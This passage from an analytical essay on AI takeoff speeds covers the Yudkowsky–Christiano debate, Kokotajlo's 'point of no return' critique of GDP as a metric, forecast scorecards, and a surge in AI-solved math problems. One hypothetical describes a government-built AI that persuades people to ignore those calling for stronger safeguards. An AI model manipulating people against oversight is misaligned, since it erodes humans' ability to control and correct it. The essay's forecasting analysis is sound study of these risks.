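Progress so far can't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky also expects steady growth until the decisive moment. He and Christiano had great trouble finding anything to bet on, but eventually chose whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students, by around 2025. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that several models solved five of the six problems in July 2025, a result few people had expected so soon. Alexander had advised readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky's view if AI won, but he admitted he hadn't worked out how the bet related to the disagreement.

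### Whether output is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, rejected Christiano's measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. One set of AI abilities would bring about that point after some delay, and one set would speed up economic growth after some delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets are the same or that the delays are similar, so growth could speed up years before or after the point of no return.

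Kokotajlo gives several reasons why faster economic growth might come second. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms. AI also has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, and little of it would reach the market.

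Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend. Growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Someone watching only output would have noticed the change long after the conquered peoples had lost most of their power to reverse it. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, since other historical cases might support the opposite conclusion.

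He describes two futures in which Christiano's test gives the wrong idea:

- AI improves gradually, with plenty of warning, but new technology takes several years to spread through the economy. Before robots and self-driving cars have spread far enough to raise growth, much more powerful AI arrives. Growth then goes from 3 per cent a year to 300 without ever passing through 30.
- A government gathers the country's computers and suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It soon persuades people to ignore those who want stronger safeguards. Because it is so expensive, the economy speeds up slowly, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

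In the first future, progress in AI is gradual but the economy changes suddenly. Weak links make this more likely, because the tasks that AI can't do may limit output until AI can do nearly all of them.

It can happen even without any obstacle, because AI starts out as a tiny part of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026, less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much AI adds, but suppose AI's contribution began at 0.1 per cent and grew at a constant rate, tripling each year. After two years it would still be below 1 per cent. In the fourth year alone it would rise from 2.7 to 8.1 per cent, adding more than the world economy normally grows in a year.

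Kokotajlo would judge how gradual a takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return rather than by output. He asks whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn, the leading AI systems differ from one another, people are worried, several developers are near the front, and the world has already become strange. By some of these measures, takeoff has been gradual so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have solved Millennium Prize problems within three months of each other, and OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people.

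Kokotajlo concedes that his criteria have no exact thresholds, so two people could look at the same events and disagree about whether enough of the criteria were met. Christiano's test has the advantage that he stated it in advance and that almost any large effect of AI should eventually show up in it. But it is better for judging afterwards what kind of takeoff happened than for deciding when to act.

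### How the forecasts have turned out

Both sides agreed that they should make predictions about the following few years and compare the results. Many other people have since made numerical forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored them against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

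| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath problems solved | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

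Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. *AI 2027*, which many people regarded as extreme, was much more accurate. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario.

These errors were about how fast AI would improve, so they don't by themselves favour Yudkowsky. Todd was wrong partly because he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow halfway back to the older trend, but it continued at the faster rate. A forecaster who had extended the recent trend would have done better, as Christiano would expect. Todd also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as small, when it can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

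Mathematics is harder to explain in this way. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but it did so in 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, because he expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

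*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a similar failure on a larger scale. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computing power it would need and how quickly developers could supply it. Computing power grew much as the forecast assumed, and it did drive progress. But the headline date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra's trends were smooth and largely right, yet people couldn't use them to predict when the result they cared about would arrive. This is Yudkowsky's complaint about trends, although an error of twenty years doesn't show that AI progress was sudden.

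Economic statistics have changed far less than AI's abilities. Todd correctly predicted that AI would have had no large effect on output or employment by now. The commentator Richard Hanania finds this puzzling. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he argues that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but the growth and job losses that many of them expected to follow have not appeared.

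Weak links may be one reason. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026), a blogger who does mathematics reports that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates that overall productivity has risen by only about 50 per cent. Much of the work is still deciding what to prove and making the result clear. There is another kind of gap in computer security, where METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the number of known software flaws had grown much faster than the number that attackers were exploiting.

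AI's weak economic effects so far are some evidence against Christiano's broader picture, in which weaker AI transforms the world before the most powerful systems arrive. AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is not weak, yet the economy still looks fairly normal. His forecast hasn't failed his test, though, because it can't fail until output doubles within a year. If AI that could do nearly everything arrived in the next couple of years, it would enter a world much more like the one Yudkowsky described. If growth instead picks up over several years as companies reorganise around AI, the weak effects so far will look like an ordinary delay.

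### Thirty-two problems in six months

The best candidate for a real jump is in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved, by people or AI. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

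At most 31 of the problems fell in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the old rate was at most 0.91 a year. On AI Impacts' measure, after subtracting the half-year that passed, the jump comes to:

jump ≥ 32 ÷ 0.91 − 0.5 ≈ 35 years

That is well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large jump. It would reach a century only if mathematicians had resolved ten or fewer of the problems in those 34 years.

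Whether progress jumped depends on how finely one divides the time. If each solution is a separate point on the graph, each is worth a little over one year of earlier progress, so none is a large jump. But the rate of progress rose at least seventyfold. This is less like the first flight across the Atlantic than like the jet cars, which made the land speed record climb much faster without any single jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

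On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 372 long-standing problems all at once. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that they included 90 of the 500 leading open problems on another ranking. If people had been solving the same share of those 500 each year as of djbinder's 100, that release equalled at least 20 years of earlier progress. The single release date makes the progress look more sudden than it was, because OpenAI had collected the solutions over several weeks.

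Part of the increase also comes from the number of attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems, which means they solved about 9 per cent. No mathematics department could seriously try that many open problems in a few weeks. At the same success rate, an AI that could attempt only 40 would have solved about four.

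#### A measure chosen afterwards

The measure might overstate the change because djbinder chose it after the wave of results, and people looking for a jump tend to look where one has just happened. AI Impacts excludes contrived measures from its study for this reason, and it also excludes measures that nobody is trying to improve. Solving famous problems meets the second criterion, since mathematicians have always tried hard to do it.

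Dates in such lists can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier but only just noticed. METR prefers lists that mathematicians drew up long before the recent results, such as Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize problems, but still calls the rate of solving them a crude measure. The rate doesn't show how valuable each solution is.

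The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that people had for decades named its proof as the result that would warn of dangerously advanced AI. Its significance therefore can't be dismissed as hindsight. One week before the proof appeared in November 2026, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

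OpenAI's October release had already given them a strong hint, because it included a proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, which was itself a huge advance. So a slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano would predict, but only about six weeks before the full result.

The longer history also includes the intermediate stages he expects. Dynomight considered language models toys in 2024, sometimes useful in early autumn 2025, and astonishing by early 2026. Many mathematicians were using AI before it solved any famous problems. Yet the whole change took about two years, and most people who could see the earlier stages did not foresee the later ones.

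The number of famous open problems solved by AI would probably rise sharply even if AI's ability improved smoothly. A problem stays open only if the best mathematicians have failed to solve it, so AI that is almost as good as they are will solve very few, while AI that is somewhat better may solve many within a short time. This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky has in mind, and it results from how people choose the problems.

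Christiano's investment argument also has less force in mathematics. A famous proof earns its finder very little money, so investors had little reason to pay for each small improvement. AI companies worked on mathematics largely because it is useful for testing and training models. A similar jump in the number of jobs AI can do, where the payoff is enormous and obvious, would be much stronger evidence against his view.

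Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. If so, AI research could change as quickly as mathematics did. World output figures would give little warning, because statisticians publish them months later and a wave of progress like this one lasts about half a year.
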